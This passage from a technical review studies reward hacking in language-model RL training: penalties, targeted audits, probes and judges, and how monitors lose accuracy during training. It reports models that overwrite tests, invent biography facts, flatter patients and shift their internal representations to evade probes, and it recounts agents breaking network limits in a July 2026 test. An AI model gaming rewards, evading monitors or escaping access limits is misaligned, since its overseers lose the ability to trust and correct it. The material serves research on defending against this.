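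In this example, even checking every answer doesn't deter the hidden exploit, but a larger penalty would. The hidden exploit gains 1.95 − 0.5 = 1.45 before any penalty, and a check exposes it a tenth of the time, so the penalty has to exceed 1.45 ÷ 0.1 = 14.5 if designers check everything, or 145 if they check one answer in ten. If hiding the exploit removed all the evidence, checks would never expose it and no penalty would be large enough. Designers would then have to preserve better evidence, increase the reward lost by hiding (here, to more than 1.95) or reduce what the exploit gains.

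Large penalties also fail if the agent can find out whether a check is coming. Suppose that finding out reduces its reward by 0.3. An agent that exploits only when it won't be checked gains (1 − p) × 1.95 − 0.3, which is positive unless designers check at least 85% of answers. The size of the penalty does not affect this gain because the agent never incurs it. Gans and Holden point out that very rare, very severe checks are the most vulnerable to this strategy. When a policy writes a single answer, designers can wait until it is written to decide whether to check it. An agent that works for hours in an environment containing parts of its own grading system has more opportunity to learn whether a check is coming.

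Designers could also train agents to be averse to variation in their scores, which would make exploits less attractive when the evaluator is chosen at random. Gans and Holden find that more risk aversion lowers the value of an exploit but can also lead to more concealment. Some finite level of risk aversion deters the exploit only if, after subtracting what the agent loses by hiding it, the exploit scores worse than authorised work under the evaluator that would expose it.

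### Credit for stopping

Some tasks have no authorised solution. If stopping earns nothing, trying an exploit does not itself reduce reward, and a caught exploit loses only the reward for the task, then exploiting is never worse than stopping. In the coding task, the exploit would earn 3.5 × (1 − p) on average, which is above zero unless designers check every passing answer.

Giving credit for stopping changes this without a larger penalty. If an agent earns 1 for reporting that it can't solve a problem, exploiting is no longer worthwhile once designers check more than 71% of passing answers. Gans and Holden draw on Nussim and Tabbach (2009), who showed that a better legal alternative reduces both crime and offenders' efforts to avoid detection. A penalty, by contrast, encourages those who still offend to hide it. However, a credit of 1 also exceeds what honest work earns on any problem that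 the policy solves less than a sixth of the time, so training would discourage attempts at hard problems.

Gans and Holden use their conditions to explain an incident in July 2026. During OpenAI's internal cybersecurity tests, AI agents got around the limits on their network access and broke into some of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. On their reading, oversight failed because the sanction was too small and OpenAI fixed the grader too early, not because of concealment, since evidence of the main violation survived the agents' attempts to alter it. The agents expected disqualification at worst, which could take away no more than the credit for the task. Most of the tasks that the agents discussed with each other had never been solved by any OpenAI model, so they had little credit to lose, and stopping earned nothing. Because the grader was fixed in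 advance, it was also worthwhile for the agents to learn how it worked.

This explanation assumes that the agents compare expected scores. A sanction may not have this effect on an agent that has not learned to avoid it, and Gans and Holden acknowledge that a nominal sanction need not change how an agent ranks its actions. *Guardrails Between Agents* (2026) describes a simulated society of AI agents in which one agent, instructed in its profile to create conflict, received 54 of the 57 sanctions and kept committing crimes. Across all sanctioned agents, the median time until the next crime was one hour of game time. The sanctions did not change the agents' instructions, and the most-sanctioned agent treated reports against it as more of the conflict it was supposed to create.

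A penalty in training can work even if the policy does not anticipate it, because the update changes the policy directly. The penalty's effect depends on the advantages used in the update, which do not always follow expected rewards.

### Cancelling an exploit's reinforcement or reversing it

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, study training in which an automatic checker supplies the reward and sometimes accepts wrong answers. They show that designers generally cannot use what they observe during training to detect these errors, or to guarantee fewer of them without losing correct answers. Additional checks on a sample of answers can supply the missing information. Moya and colleagues use these checks to construct a correction that makes accepted errors less likely and correct answers more likely, provided that it outweighs the push towards errors from the checker's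 reward.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Audit Where Hacks Pay*, calculate this push for GRPO, the training method used in the coding task. They assume two automated checks. A weak check runs on every answer, and the policy can fool it. A strong check determines whether an answer that passed the weak one is genuine, but designers can run it on only some answers.

An obvious choice is to give a caught exploit b, the reward for failing, because the answer would have earned that without cheating. Suppose that in a group of 16 answers, 4 are exploits and the other 12 fail, and that the strong check covers all 4 exploits.

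| | Exploits | Failed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Advantage with no check | +1.68 | −0.56 |
| Caught exploits earn 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Caught exploits earn −2.5 | −1.68 | +0.56 |

With the fail reward, all 16 answers score 0.5, so every advantage is zero. The check stops this group from reinforcing the exploits, but the group doesn't discourage them either. Exploits in unchecked groups still get positive advantages, so training on the whole batch can continue to favour exploiting.

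Li and colleagues propose the reflected penalty, which gives a caught exploit a reward of 2b − a, as far below the fail reward b as the pass reward a is above it. In the coding task, this is 2 × 0.5 − 3.5 = −2.5. If every passing answer in a group is an exploit, the penalty reverses the sign of each advantage but keeps its size, so training pushes the policy away from the exploit as strongly as it would otherwise have pushed towards it. This makes failed attempts more likely, but does not by itself teach the policy to solve the problem.

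The fail reward works better when the group also contains honest solutions. Exploits then score below the group's average, so their advantage is negative, as it was under the penalty of 3.0 in the earlier example with two honest solutions. But such groups are rare on hard problems, where the exploit is most useful to the policy. A partial discount that leaves a caught exploit with more than the fail reward is weaker still, because exploits keep a positive advantage whenever no answer in the group is honest and correct.

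### Where a check changes the most

The advantage of an unchecked exploit depends on how many other answers in its group pass. In a group of K answers with k passes, where the rest all earn the fail reward, each passing answer has an advantage of

√[(K − 1)(K − k) ÷ (Kk)].

For 16 answers, this is 3.75 when one answer passes, 1.68 when four pass and 0.56 when 12 pass. The 3.75 is slightly lower than the earlier 3.87 because Li and colleagues divide by 15 instead of 16 to compute the variance.

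If the only passing answer in a group is an exploit, a single check with the reflected penalty changes its advantage from +3.75 to −3.75. In a group with 12 exploits, each check changes one advantage from +0.56 to −0.56, so a check in the first group has almost seven times the effect. If all 16 answers are exploits, checking all of them has no effect.

Li and colleagues therefore start with the groups that have the fewest passes, check every passing answer in them, and move up to groups with more passes until the budget runs out. They prove that this minimises the total advantage left on exploits among rules that check whole groups, choose them only by their number of passes and give every caught exploit the same reward. The proof requires that a check never becomes more valuable as the number of passes rises. In the simple case above, this holds as long as passes are no more likely to be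 exploits in groups with many passes than in groups with few.

### Targeted and random checks in training

Li and colleagues tested the rule in the coding task, which they call LeetCode, and in Countdown-Code, a puzzle environment where the model has to combine given numbers into an expression that equals a target. In Countdown-Code, the model writes both a solution file and a test file, and the usual exploit is to change the target in the solution file to whatever the model's expression equals. The strong check there compares the expression with the original numbers and target. In LeetCode, the strong check is the problem's real test suite.

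| | LeetCode | Countdown-Code |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Qwen3-4B | Qwen2.5-3B |
| Answers per step | 16 prompts × 16 | 32 prompts × 8 |
| Reward for passing and failing | 3.5 and 0.5 | 1.2 and 0.2 |
| Reflected penalty | −2.5 | −0.8 |
| Share of passing answers checked | 33% | 28% |
| Share of exploits at the start | 24.2% | 25.4% |

Within each environment, every run lasted 40 steps and started from the same partly trained model, which had already begun to exploit. The main comparisons used three repetitions with different random seeds. The next table shows the LeetCode results for the last ten steps. The middle column counts answers that pass only because they overwrite the tests, and the last column counts all answers that overwrite them, including those with correct code.

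| Checks and reward for a caught exploit | Exploits | Answers overwriting the tests |
|---|---|---|
| None (one seed) | 53.4% | 98.3% |
| A third, random answers, −2.5 | 45.6–55.8% | 90.9–93.0% |
| A third, random groups, −2.5 | 36.3–51.7% | 83.7–94.5% |
| A third, groups with fewest passes, −2.5 | 0–0.16% | 0.12–0.39% |
| All passing answers, 0.5 | 1.4–21.1% | 1.8–43.0% |
| All passing answers, −2.5 | 0% | 0–0.12% |

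Targeted checks removed the exploit within about ten steps in every seed. Random checks with the same penalty and budget rule did little or nothing. On new problems, the models trained with random group checks exploited the tests in 49% to 62% of answers, compared with at most 0.3% after targeted checks. The share of correct answers was about the same.

The targeted rule also needed only 53% as many strong checks as random group checks, for example 1,385 instead of 2,451 in one seed. The budget is a fraction of the passing answers, so once exploits disappear, fewer answers pass and fewer need checking. In Countdown-Code, the one run with random group checks used 69% more checks than targeted checking and ended with 50% exploits, compared with 0.08% for targeted checking.

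Random checks on a third of passing answers failed because most policies, as the last column shows, tried to solve the problem and also overwrote the tests as a backup. The break-even calculation, which required checks on only 32.5% of passing answers at a solve rate of 35%, assumed that a policy either exploits or works honestly. If the code was correct, the answer counted as correct and kept its reward of 3.5 even after a strong check. The backup mattered only when the code was wrong. It then earned 3.5 if nobody checked and −2.5 if somebody did, compared with 0.5 for failing without it. The backup is therefore worthwhile whenever designers check fewer than half of the passing answers, whatever the solve rate.

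The same calculation explains why results were mixed when every output was checked and caught exploits earned the fail reward. A backup exploit that is always caught earns 0.5, the same as the policy would have earned without it, so the reward doesn't favour dropping it. Final overwriting rates ranged from 1.8% to 43% across seeds.

The targeted rule also needs the reflected penalty. In a single-seed comparison, Li and colleagues checked the eight groups with the fewest passes at each step. When caught exploits earned 0.5, 46% of answers were exploits at the end, slightly more than the 42% when eight random groups were checked. When caught exploits earned −2.5, the final share was 0.04%. With the 0.5 reward, exploiting spread to problems where most answers passed, which the rule did not select for checking. The share of exploits in groups with at least 12 passes rose from about half to more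 than 80%.

### Why a larger penalty may not replace checks

In Becker's argument, designers can always check fewer outputs and penalise caught exploits more. GRPO limits this because a larger penalty also raises the standard deviation of the group's rewards, and dividing by that standard deviation cancels much of the increase in the penalty.

When a group contains only exploits and failed attempts, and every exploit is checked, the cancellation is complete, so any reward below 0.5 for a caught exploit produces the same advantages, apart from a tiny constant in the formula. In one run with targeted checks, a penalty reward of −0.25 suppressed the exploit just as −2.5 did. If designers check a random share p of such groups, the push towards the exploit is reversed in the checked groups and unchanged in the rest, so the average push is proportional to (1 − p) − p = 1 − 2p. However large the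 penalty, the average push favours exploiting unless designers check more than half of the groups.

In a test close to this case, Li and colleagues checked a random 40% of groups and gave caught exploits −11.5. According to the expected-reward table, checking 20% would have been enough with a penalty that large, but the exploit persisted in both seeds. Checking 40% of answers individually with the same penalty worked better. It suppressed the exploit in one seed and left it at 13.7% in the other.

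Targeted checks also need a minimum budget. With the usual penalty of −2.5, checking 20% of passing answers was enough in both LeetCode seeds, but checking 10% left final exploit rates of 40% and 45%. Increasing the penalty to −11.5 at the 10% budget suppressed exploits only temporarily. The exploit rate dropped to 2%, climbed back to 10% by the end of the run, and reached 45% within ten steps when Li and colleagues continued training.

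Designers can get around this by increasing the correction after the division. In a single run, Li and colleagues multiplied the change in the checked groups' advantages by 3.1, and a 10% budget reduced exploits to 0.04% with a third of the checks that the targeted rule used at its standard budget. This restores Becker's tradeoff, in which larger penalties make up for less frequent checks, but applies it to the advantages, which directly determine the update.

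### The accuracy cost of random corrections

Without the division, the exchange works on average as Becker described. Li and colleagues prove that if the advantage is an answer's reward minus the group's mean, the average update depends on the checks only through the probability of checking each exploit multiplied by the reward it loses when caught. This is the same product as pF.

Under inverse-propensity weighting, the designers check each passing answer with a fixed probability and divide the deduction for a caught exploit by that probability. In Countdown-Code, lowering an exploit's reward from 1.2 to the reflected penalty of −0.8 takes a deduction of 2. If the designers check 28% of passing answers, the deduction becomes 2 ÷ 0.28 = 7.14, so a caught exploit earns −5.94. Averaged over checked and unchecked cases, an exploit earns −0.8, as if the strong check covered every answer.

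This method also suppressed the exploit in Countdown-Code to below 1% in all three seeds. But the resulting models solved a smaller share of new puzzles than those trained with targeted checks, by 6.1 to 11.8 percentage points. In the seed with the largest gap, they solved about 41%, compared with 52%. Part of the difference came from answers cut off by the length limit, but a gap of at least 4.5 points remained among finished answers.

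Sakib and colleagues designed another correction, which checks whole groups at random and enlarges the change in their advantages. It also matches a full check on average. In Countdown-Code, it reduced exploits to between 0.35% and 2.19%, but accuracy was 8.0 to 11.5 points lower than with targeted checks. In LeetCode, accuracy did not detectably differ, though it hardly moved there even when exploits were widespread.

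Li and colleagues also trained models with the strong check on every passing answer. Their accuracy was within about two points of the targeted rule's, though the targeted rule needed only 28% as many checks. The randomness of the corrections and the choice of groups to check therefore lowered accuracy, not the average update. When Li and colleagues directed the Sakib correction towards groups with fewer passes, in a single run, accuracy rose by 6.8 points and came within 1.2 points of the targeted rule's. They could not determine which part of the randomness lowers accuracy.

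Combining inverse-propensity weighting with the usual division by the standard deviation is worse, because the deduction is so large. Suppose a Countdown-Code group has four exploits and four failed attempts, and the overseer catches one exploit. The caught exploit's reward of −5.94 lowers the group's mean. Its advantage is −2.42, but the three uncaught exploits still get +0.59 each, so training continues to reinforce them. At the end of the run that used this combination, 19% of answers were exploits.

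Li and colleagues also tried an adapted version of Moya and colleagues' correction, which keeps the weak check's reward and adds a separate push away from exploits, but exploits rose to 65%. The original version had made the policy collapse within one step in this environment, and the original version's guarantees do not cover the adaptation. In their own experiments, including one with a language model, Moya and colleagues found that partial checking reduced accepted errors and increased correctness.

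### Predicting whether a set of checks will work

Before a run, designers can estimate whether their planned checks will push the policy away from the exploit. Li and colleagues sampled answers to about 1,000 prompts from the starting model, applied the planned checks and penalty, and added up the advantages of all exploits. They predicted an exploit rate below 2% by the end of training if the sum was negative, and at least 10% if it was positive.

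The prediction was right for 33 of 39 runs. Li and colleagues recorded 16 of the 39 predictions before the runs started, and 13 of those were right. The other three runs ended between the two thresholds, each closer to the predicted one. Many of the 39 runs were close variants of each other, and Li and colleagues did not compare the method with a simpler way of predicting the outcome.

The sign of the sum is more informative than its size. A more elaborate rule that checked only parts of groups made the sum more negative than the targeted rule did, but left more exploits in training (48% compared with 31%). Both runs had a budget of 20% and started from a model that had trained on the exploit for 40 steps longer. The targeted rule had succeeded with that budget from the earlier starting point, so the delay may have made the exploit harder to remove. The sum also gave a wrong prediction for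 the continued run with the penalty of −11.5, where exploits rose to 40.5% instead of staying below 10%.

Computing the sum requires knowing which sampled answers are exploits, and all of these results assume that the strong check is always right. Occasional random errors would raise the number of checks needed. If the strong check caught 90% of exploits and wrongly rejected 10% of correct solutions, the share of passing answers to check in the first table would rise from 32.5% to about 38% for a caught-exploit reward of −2.5. A kind of exploit that the strong check consistently missed would be a more serious problem, and Li and colleagues warn that training would push the policy towards it.

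## Setting the strength of oversight against task performance

Designers can calculate a break-even penalty in advance, but the rates it depends on change during training, so designers need training runs to check it. Wong and colleagues used their 670 runs to study how designers should apply monitors.

### The environments, monitors and baselines

The experiments trained Qwen3-4B to answer without first writing out its reasoning. Each setting was repeated with ten random seeds, which mainly change the order of the training problems. Besides the coding and medical tasks, the experiments included a biography task, in which the model writes a paragraph about a famous person. Other language models list the factual claims in the paragraph, check each one against Wikipedia and rate the writing. The paragraph gets a detail score for the number of claims (up to 15), a correctness score for the share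 that Wikipedia supports, and a quality score. The reward counts the detail score double, which creates the loophole. The model could earn more by adding true facts, but it learns to add invented ones.

The monitors are probes and language-model judges. By default, an answer whose monitor score passes a cut-off loses as much reward as a correct answer gains, which is 3.0 in the coding task.

For comparison, Wong and colleagues also measured the model before training, after training without the loophole, and after training with the loophole but no monitor. They count a coding run as hacking if exploits outnumber correct answers, or if answers degenerate so much that fewer than about 6% are correct.

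Without a monitor, every coding run on the standard problems ended in hacking. With the default penalty, most runs still did. Models trained against the judge solved slightly more problems than before training, but far fewer than models trained without the loophole. Models trained against the probe solved slightly fewer than before training.

### Too weak and too strong

Wong and colleagues varied the strength of oversight in three ways:

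| | Weak | Medium | Strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Form | Screening | Fixed penalty above a cut-off | Penalty that grows with the monitor's score |
| Weight | 1.5 | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Probe's target false-positive rate | 1% | 5% | 10% |
| Judge's target false-positive rate | 2.1% | 3.5% | Highest possible |

Oversight strength was measured as the monitor's share of the reward, which is the average size of the penalty divided by the rest of the reward over the first 20 steps. Across settings, a larger share went with fewer runs that hacked or degenerated (r = −0.65). Half-weight penalties and strict cut-offs did not reduce hacking. In those runs the policy adopted the exploit without first learning to evade the monitor, as the break-even calculation would predict.

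Strong penalties failed differently. With a graded penalty at double weight, 40% of runs ended up producing useless answers. A graded penalty lowers the reward for almost every answer, and at this weight the average deduction was close to 3.0, the full reward for passing the tests. A correct solution with an average monitor score then earned about 0.5, no more than a trivial program with a monitor score of zero. An honest failed attempt earned about −2.5, less than the 0 for a blank answer.

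Stronger penalties also made the probe less effective. Wong and colleagues ran the probe on the same text twice, once with the trained model's activations and once with the original model's. If the trained model's activations give a lower score, the policy has changed how it represents the text, not only what it writes. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average drop was 0.24 with the default penalty and 0.62 in runs that degenerated against a probe. The drop tended to be larger when the monitor share was larger, but the correlation was weak (r = −0.24). The drop was largest at the layer the probe reads, smaller at a nearby layer and absent at an early one.

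In every run with a probe penalty, the policy first adopted exploits that the probe already tended to miss. Its activations shifted only after exploiting had become common, so the shift doesn't explain why hacking began, but it does make the probe less useful afterwards.

A probe can also become worse at detecting exploits when the policy never hacks. In one run with the loose cut-off, the probe flagged about 60% of answers at the start, all of them wrongly. By step 400 it flagged almost none, and the policy had never adopted the exploit. When Wong and colleagues tested the probe on exploits saved from other runs, its detection rate had dropped from 89% to 48%. A designer who checked only the answers would have missed this drop and judged the run a success.

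The monitor's share is useful for comparing settings of one monitor, but not for comparing monitors. It counts penalties over the first 20 steps, which contain almost no exploits, so nearly all of those penalties fall on honest answers. The standard probe flags 9.6% of honest answers, so a penalty of 3.0 subtracts about 0.29 on average. The rest of the reward is about 1.1 at a solve rate of 20%, which makes the share about 0.26. A perfect monitor would have a share of zero and could still suppress the exploit. For any given monitor, a higher weight or a looser cut-off lowers the average reward for both exploits and honest work. Only a better monitor can improve this trade-off.

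### Why accuracy before training predicted little

The default penalties were below break-even, so they might have failed even without evasion. Simulated monitors, which make random errors at a fixed rate, help separate the effect of low penalties from that of evasion. Wong and colleagues found that simulated monitors with 70% and 90% accuracy suppressed hacking and preserved performance at least as well as real monitors of equal or higher accuracy.

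This is expected for the 90% monitor, since honest work earned more reward than exploiting (1.25 against 0.8). The 70% monitor is more informative because its break-even penalty is higher than that of the probe or the judge, which were 76% and 86% accurate on held-out coding answers. All three used a penalty of 3.0, so the size of the penalty can't explain why the real monitors did no better.

This is probably because random errors leave the policy nothing to learn. Suppose a monitor catches two thirds of exploits and the penalty is 3.0. If its misses are random, every kind of exploit earns 3.5 − 2.0 = 1.5 on average. Now suppose there are three equally common kinds of exploit, and the monitor always catches two of them and never the third. It still catches two thirds of exploits before training, but the third kind earns the full 3.5. Training makes that kind more common, so the detection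 rate falls towards zero.

Real monitors made errors of this second kind. Wong and colleagues tested 70 textual features of exploits and found that 37 correlated with the judge's accuracy. Most of the correlations were weak, but one feature associated with missed exploits appeared in 5% of exploits in unmonitored runs and 29% in runs with the judge.

The judges also shared weaknesses. In three runs, the accuracy of the judge used in training dropped by 43%. On the same answers, the accuracy of three judges not used in training dropped by 30% to 34%. A second judge is therefore not an independent check, although Wong and colleagues note that stronger judges or better instructions might change this.

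### Better monitors, screening and easier problems

Tests before training did not predict which judge would work better during training. GLM 5.1 and Qwen3 235B, two language models used as judges, were both about 85% accurate and caught 67% of exploits. Yet models trained against GLM 5.1 solved 19.4% of the test problems, compared with 12.7% for models trained against Qwen3 235B. More capable judges generally lost less accuracy during training and allowed less hacking, but Wong and colleagues compared only four judges. Reasoning before scoring made Qwen3 235B more accurate by the end of training but made GLM 5.1 less accurate.

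Training the probe on the exploit itself helped more. Wong and colleagues collected answers from three runs that had ended in hacking, trained a probe on those answers, and repeated the runs with this probe as the monitor. The policy did not hack in any of the repeated runs, and its activations did not shift. On new seeds, the probe still suppressed hacking, but changes in activations lowered its scores by 0.32. These runs also used medium-difficulty problems, which by themselves make hacking less likely. Repeating a large training run to get examples for its monitor would usually cost too much.

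Screening with a probe completely prevented the activation shift, probably because an answer that passes the screen gets no extra reward for a lower monitor score. But policies still hacked the reward using exploits that the probe missed, and screening with a judge had no benefit.

Even screening with the true labels failed in four of ten seeds. Answers that overwrote the tests but also solved the problem don't count as exploits, so they stayed in training with full reward, and the policy learned to overwrite the tests regularly. This resembles the backup exploits that Li and colleagues found. Wong and colleagues therefore combine screening with a loose cut-off, which also removes many of these attempts.

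Easier problems reduced hacking even without a monitor. Wong and colleagues tried an easier problem set, which raised the model's starting success rate from 20% to 49%. The share of unmonitored runs that ended in hacking fell from 100% to 60%, and hacking began about 70 steps later on average. Among the runs that hacked, models trained on the easier set solved 4 percentage points more of the same test problems than models trained on the harder set. Extending the runs from 400 to 800 steps made almost no difference, so the easier problems had not merely delayed hacking.

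The earlier formulas suggest two reasons why a higher solve rate would reduce reward hacking. First, it lowers the break-even penalty, from 3.76 to 2.40 for the Qwen3 235B judge and from 5.80 to 3.70 for the standard probe. The default penalty of 3.0 is then above break-even for the judge but still below it for the probe. Second, GRPO reinforces an exploit less when more answers in its group pass. Giving partial credit for each test passed also makes honest attempts more rewarding, but it had no clear effect.

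### Results in the medical and biography tasks

Wong and colleagues then combined these changes in the other two tasks. They loosened the cut-offs, replaced hard problems with easier ones, and used either a stronger judge or a probe with screening. The table compares the results with unmonitored training.

| Task and monitor | Change in hacking rate | Performance |
|---|---|---|
| Medical, probe | −22.4 points | 1.2 points lower |
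| Medical, judge | −23.2 points | No loss |
| Biography, probe | −9 points | Total score 1.36 instead of 1.46 |
| Biography, judge | −86.2 points | Total score 1.25 instead of 1.46 |

In the medical task, the probe's original cut-off caught 18% of exploits and flagged 10% of honest answers. The looser cut-off caught 75% of exploits but flagged 48% of honest answers. Used as a penalty, it would have reduced the reward for the honest answers it flagged. Screening only removed them from the training data, and performance hardly changed.

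Easier questions raised the starting accuracy in the medical task from 25% to 56%, but this alone does not remove the incentive to agree with the patient. Half of the patients' suggestions are correct, so a policy that always agrees earns about 0.75 on average, more than one that ignores the suggestions and is right 56% of the time.

Wong and colleagues conclude that no method fully stopped hacking without affecting performance. The medical judge came close, reducing hacking to the rate of models trained without the loophole. That rate is an imperfect standard, though, because the model sometimes agreed with wrong diagnoses even before training.

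The biography results need careful interpretation because the total score gives full credit for invented details. Unmonitored models scored 0.96 for detail and 0.11 for correctness. With the improved judge, these scores were 0.40 and 0.32. Models trained without the loophole scored 0.37 and 0.49, so the judge removed the padding but recovered only part of the accuracy. The detail, correctness and quality scores add up to 1.27 with the judge and 1.40 without the loophole, and the difference is a fairer estimate of the lost performance. The probe did poorly because it caught only about 30% of the exploits that emerged in training, compared with 68% in advance tests.

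In both tasks, Wong and colleagues chose the cut-offs using labelled answers from the task itself. Designers who don't yet know what the exploit looks like wouldn't have these labels.

### Keeping the policy near a base policy

Another way to limit hacking is to restrict how far training can move the policy, without judging individual answers. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan, 2024) works out how much restriction this takes, assuming that the proxy and true rewards have a correlation of r on the behaviour of some base policy. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw describes the base policy's behaviour as what the designer may have had in mind when writing the reward.

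If gains over the base policy are measured in standard deviations of each reward, their bound is

true gain ≥ (1/r) × [proxy gain − √((1 − r²)χ²)].

Here χ² is the chi-squared divergence. It is the sum, over every action in every situation, of the squared change in how often the policy takes that action there, divided by the original frequency. The part of the proxy that the true reward does not explain accounts for a fraction 1 − r² of the proxy's variance under the base policy. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality then limits how much of the proxy gain can come from that part. This bound suggests subtracting √χ², weighted by √(1 − r²) times the proxy's standard deviation, from the proxy reward.

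Suppose the base policy solves a coding problem 20% of the time and exploits it 0.1% of the time, and we count only whether an answer passes. The two rewards then differ on one answer in a thousand, so r is 0.997 and the weight is only 0.079 standard deviations.

| New policy | Proxy gain | Deduction for distance | Lower bound on true gain | Actual true gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves the problem | 1.99 | 0.16 | 1.84 | 2.00 |
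| Always exploits | 1.99 | 2.49 | −0.50 | −0.50 |

Even with the small weight, always exploiting ends up worse than staying with the base policy, because χ² grows very large when rare behaviour becomes common. Here √χ² is 31.6 for the exploit and 2 for the solution, while KL divergence would be 6.9 and 1.6, a much smaller gap. But if the base policy also solved the problem only 0.1% of the time, learning to solve it would carry the same penalty as learning to exploit it, so this kind of penalty discourages new skills as well as exploits.

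In tasks with many steps, the policy must stay close to the base policy in the situations it reaches, not only in the actions it chooses. Laidlaw and colleagues give the example of a policy that controls insulin doses and, to save money, gives slightly less each time than the base policy would. Over time, the patient's blood sugar leaves the healthy range. They prove that penalising differences in action choices alone can't, in general, guarantee an improvement. When the policy writes a single answer, the two kinds of closeness are the same.

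Their experiments covered simulated traffic, pandemic and insulin control, and a language model. This table gives the median true reward over five seeds.

| | Base policy | No restraint | KL on actions | χ² on situations and actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.15 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −11.17 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −47.6 |
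| Language model | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.94 |

These figures use the best weight for each method, and finding it required the true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* points out that designers can't do this in practice. They have to estimate r, for example by having people score a sample of the base policy's behaviour, and there is no principled way to choose it. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* instead trains the policy against the worst true reward that is consistent with an assumed r. This gives the bound

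true gain ≥ r × proxy gain − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − proxy gain²).

The lower bound for the policy that always solves the problem rises from 1.84 to 1.98. The method still needs a value for r, and in a search over several values, the chosen values ranged from 0.3 for traffic to 0.9 for insulin.

Both bounds apply only if the policy does only things that the base policy sometimes does. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove that in some tasks their bound never rises above zero, even though a better policy exists. In those tasks, optimising the bound prevents a loss but may also prevent improvement.

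### Raising the penalty only while hacking exceeds a ceiling

A penalty's weight can also adjust automatically during training. In *IR³*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) start with a language model that has already learned to hack its reward. They compare its answers with those of the model before that training and infer a reward function that would explain the change. They then split this reward into features, pick out those that are unusually high on known examples of hacking, and measure hacking by how much these features contribute to the reward.

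The model then trains on the rest of the reward, with a ceiling ε on average hacking, typically 10% to 20% of its original level. The penalty's weight λ is repeatedly replaced by

max(0, λ + α × (measured hacking − ε)),

where α is a step size. If the ceiling is 0.15 and α is 0.5, measured hacking of 1.0 raises the weight by 0.425, and measured hacking of 0.05 lowers it by 0.05.

The adaptive weight worked about as well as a fixed penalty on the same features. In one test, the original model refused 23.4% of harmless requests. The refusal rate fell to 8.8% with the adaptive weight, 8.2% with the fixed penalty and 18.2% with a KL penalty. The adaptive method's benefit is therefore that designers don't have to tune the weight.

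Designers still have to choose the ceiling, and they need about 100 to 500 labelled examples of hacking. Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that needing these examples limits the method to exploits designers already know something about, and that the method repairs a model only after its original training has finished.

They also say the ceiling is guaranteed to hold once training converges, but the guarantee covers only measured hacking. Suppose designers applied the same rule to the coding task and capped the share of answers that a monitor flags. The standard probe flags 9.6% of honest answers, so an honest policy could not meet a ceiling of 5%. The penalty weight would keep rising, which is how penalties came to dominate the reward in the degenerate runs. The ceiling therefore has to be above the monitor's false-positive rate.

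Evasion causes the opposite problem. If 30% of answers are exploits and the detection rate falls from 67% to 20%, the share of answers correctly flagged as exploits falls from 20% to 6%. The rule then lowers the penalty even though the policy exploits as often as before.

### Changing what the penalty covers

In *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) keep the penalty weight fixed and update the list of penalised behaviours. They trained a 35-billion-parameter model to write counselling replies and short stories. In both tasks, the main reward comes from a reward model trained on human preferences. Every five steps, a second language model reads 32 recent answers and can add one behaviour that the reward model seems to favour wrongly. An automated judge then subtracts 0.5 for each listed behaviour in an answer.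 A behaviour is removed from the list when it no longer appears in the sampled answers.

Without the penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while scores on outside benchmarks peaked and then fell. Late in training, the counselling model scored 3.84 on its benchmark with the penalties, compared with 3.39 without them, and the story model scored 60.8 compared with 56.0. Both models received lower scores from the reward model when trained with the penalties.

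This method needs no examples of hacking in advance, but it reacts only after a behaviour has begun to spread. Without penalties, the share of counselling replies that began with "Okay" grew from almost none to about 60%. With the method, the share grew in the same way until the list included a penalty for that opening. The weight is fixed, but the total deduction grows with the number of listed behaviours in an answer, so an answer with four of them loses 2.0.

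### An order for the choices

The evidence supports making these choices in the following order, because each one affects the next:

1. Raise the solve rate by replacing some of the hardest problems. This lowers the penalty that any monitor needs.
2. Choose a monitor by how much of its detection rate survives a short training run, not by its accuracy beforehand. A more capable judge is a reasonable first choice.
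3. Set the cut-off. In the first steps of training, if exploits are still rare, nearly every flag is a false positive, so the share of flagged answers is an estimate of the false-positive rate. In the coding task, the cut-off can be loosened as long as the solve rate times the detection rate stays above it.
4. Set the weight above break-even, with room for the detection rate to fall. With a probe, consider screening at a loose cut-off instead of a penalty.
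5. Label new samples of answers during training and recalculate. A falling share of flagged answers is not a good enough reason to lower the weight.

The Kimi K2.5 judge illustrates the fourth step. At a solve rate of 20%, its break-even penalty is 2.91, which would rise to 4.5 if its detection rate fell by a third. Trivial answers earn more reward than honest work only when the penalty exceeds 12.8, so a weight of 5 is within the workable range even with the lower detection rate. GRPO would cancel part of the increase in weight when it divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so designers still need to test the weight in a trial run.

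Most of this advice rests on one small model that wrote no reasoning and on exploits that the researchers could label exactly. Wong and colleagues warn that larger models may evade monitors in more sophisticated ways and that probes for them may be harder to train. Baldo and colleagues' work suggests that penalties can also help a larger model, but it does not test the same cut-offs or weights. With only ten seeds, a 40% rate of degeneration means four runs, which is consistent with a true rate anywhere between about 12% and 74%. None of the runs used a human monitor. If people's errors follow patterns, as the judges' errors did, training could exploit them too.

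## Rewarding what an overseer approves of instead of what happens

The penalties discussed so far leave the proxy reward in place and subtract from it when a monitor flags the behavior, so an exploit that the monitor misses keeps its full reward. Designers can instead have an overseer rate how good each action looks when the policy takes it, and give the action no credit for rewards that arrive later. The overseer then doesn't have to detect the exploit, but this only helps against exploits that take more than one step.

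### From scoring actions to approval

In *TAMER*, Knox and Stone (2008) built an agent that learns to predict a person's scores for its actions and takes the action with the highest predicted score. It learned to clear more than 50 lines of Tetris on average by its third game, about ten times faster than the best agents that learned without a person.

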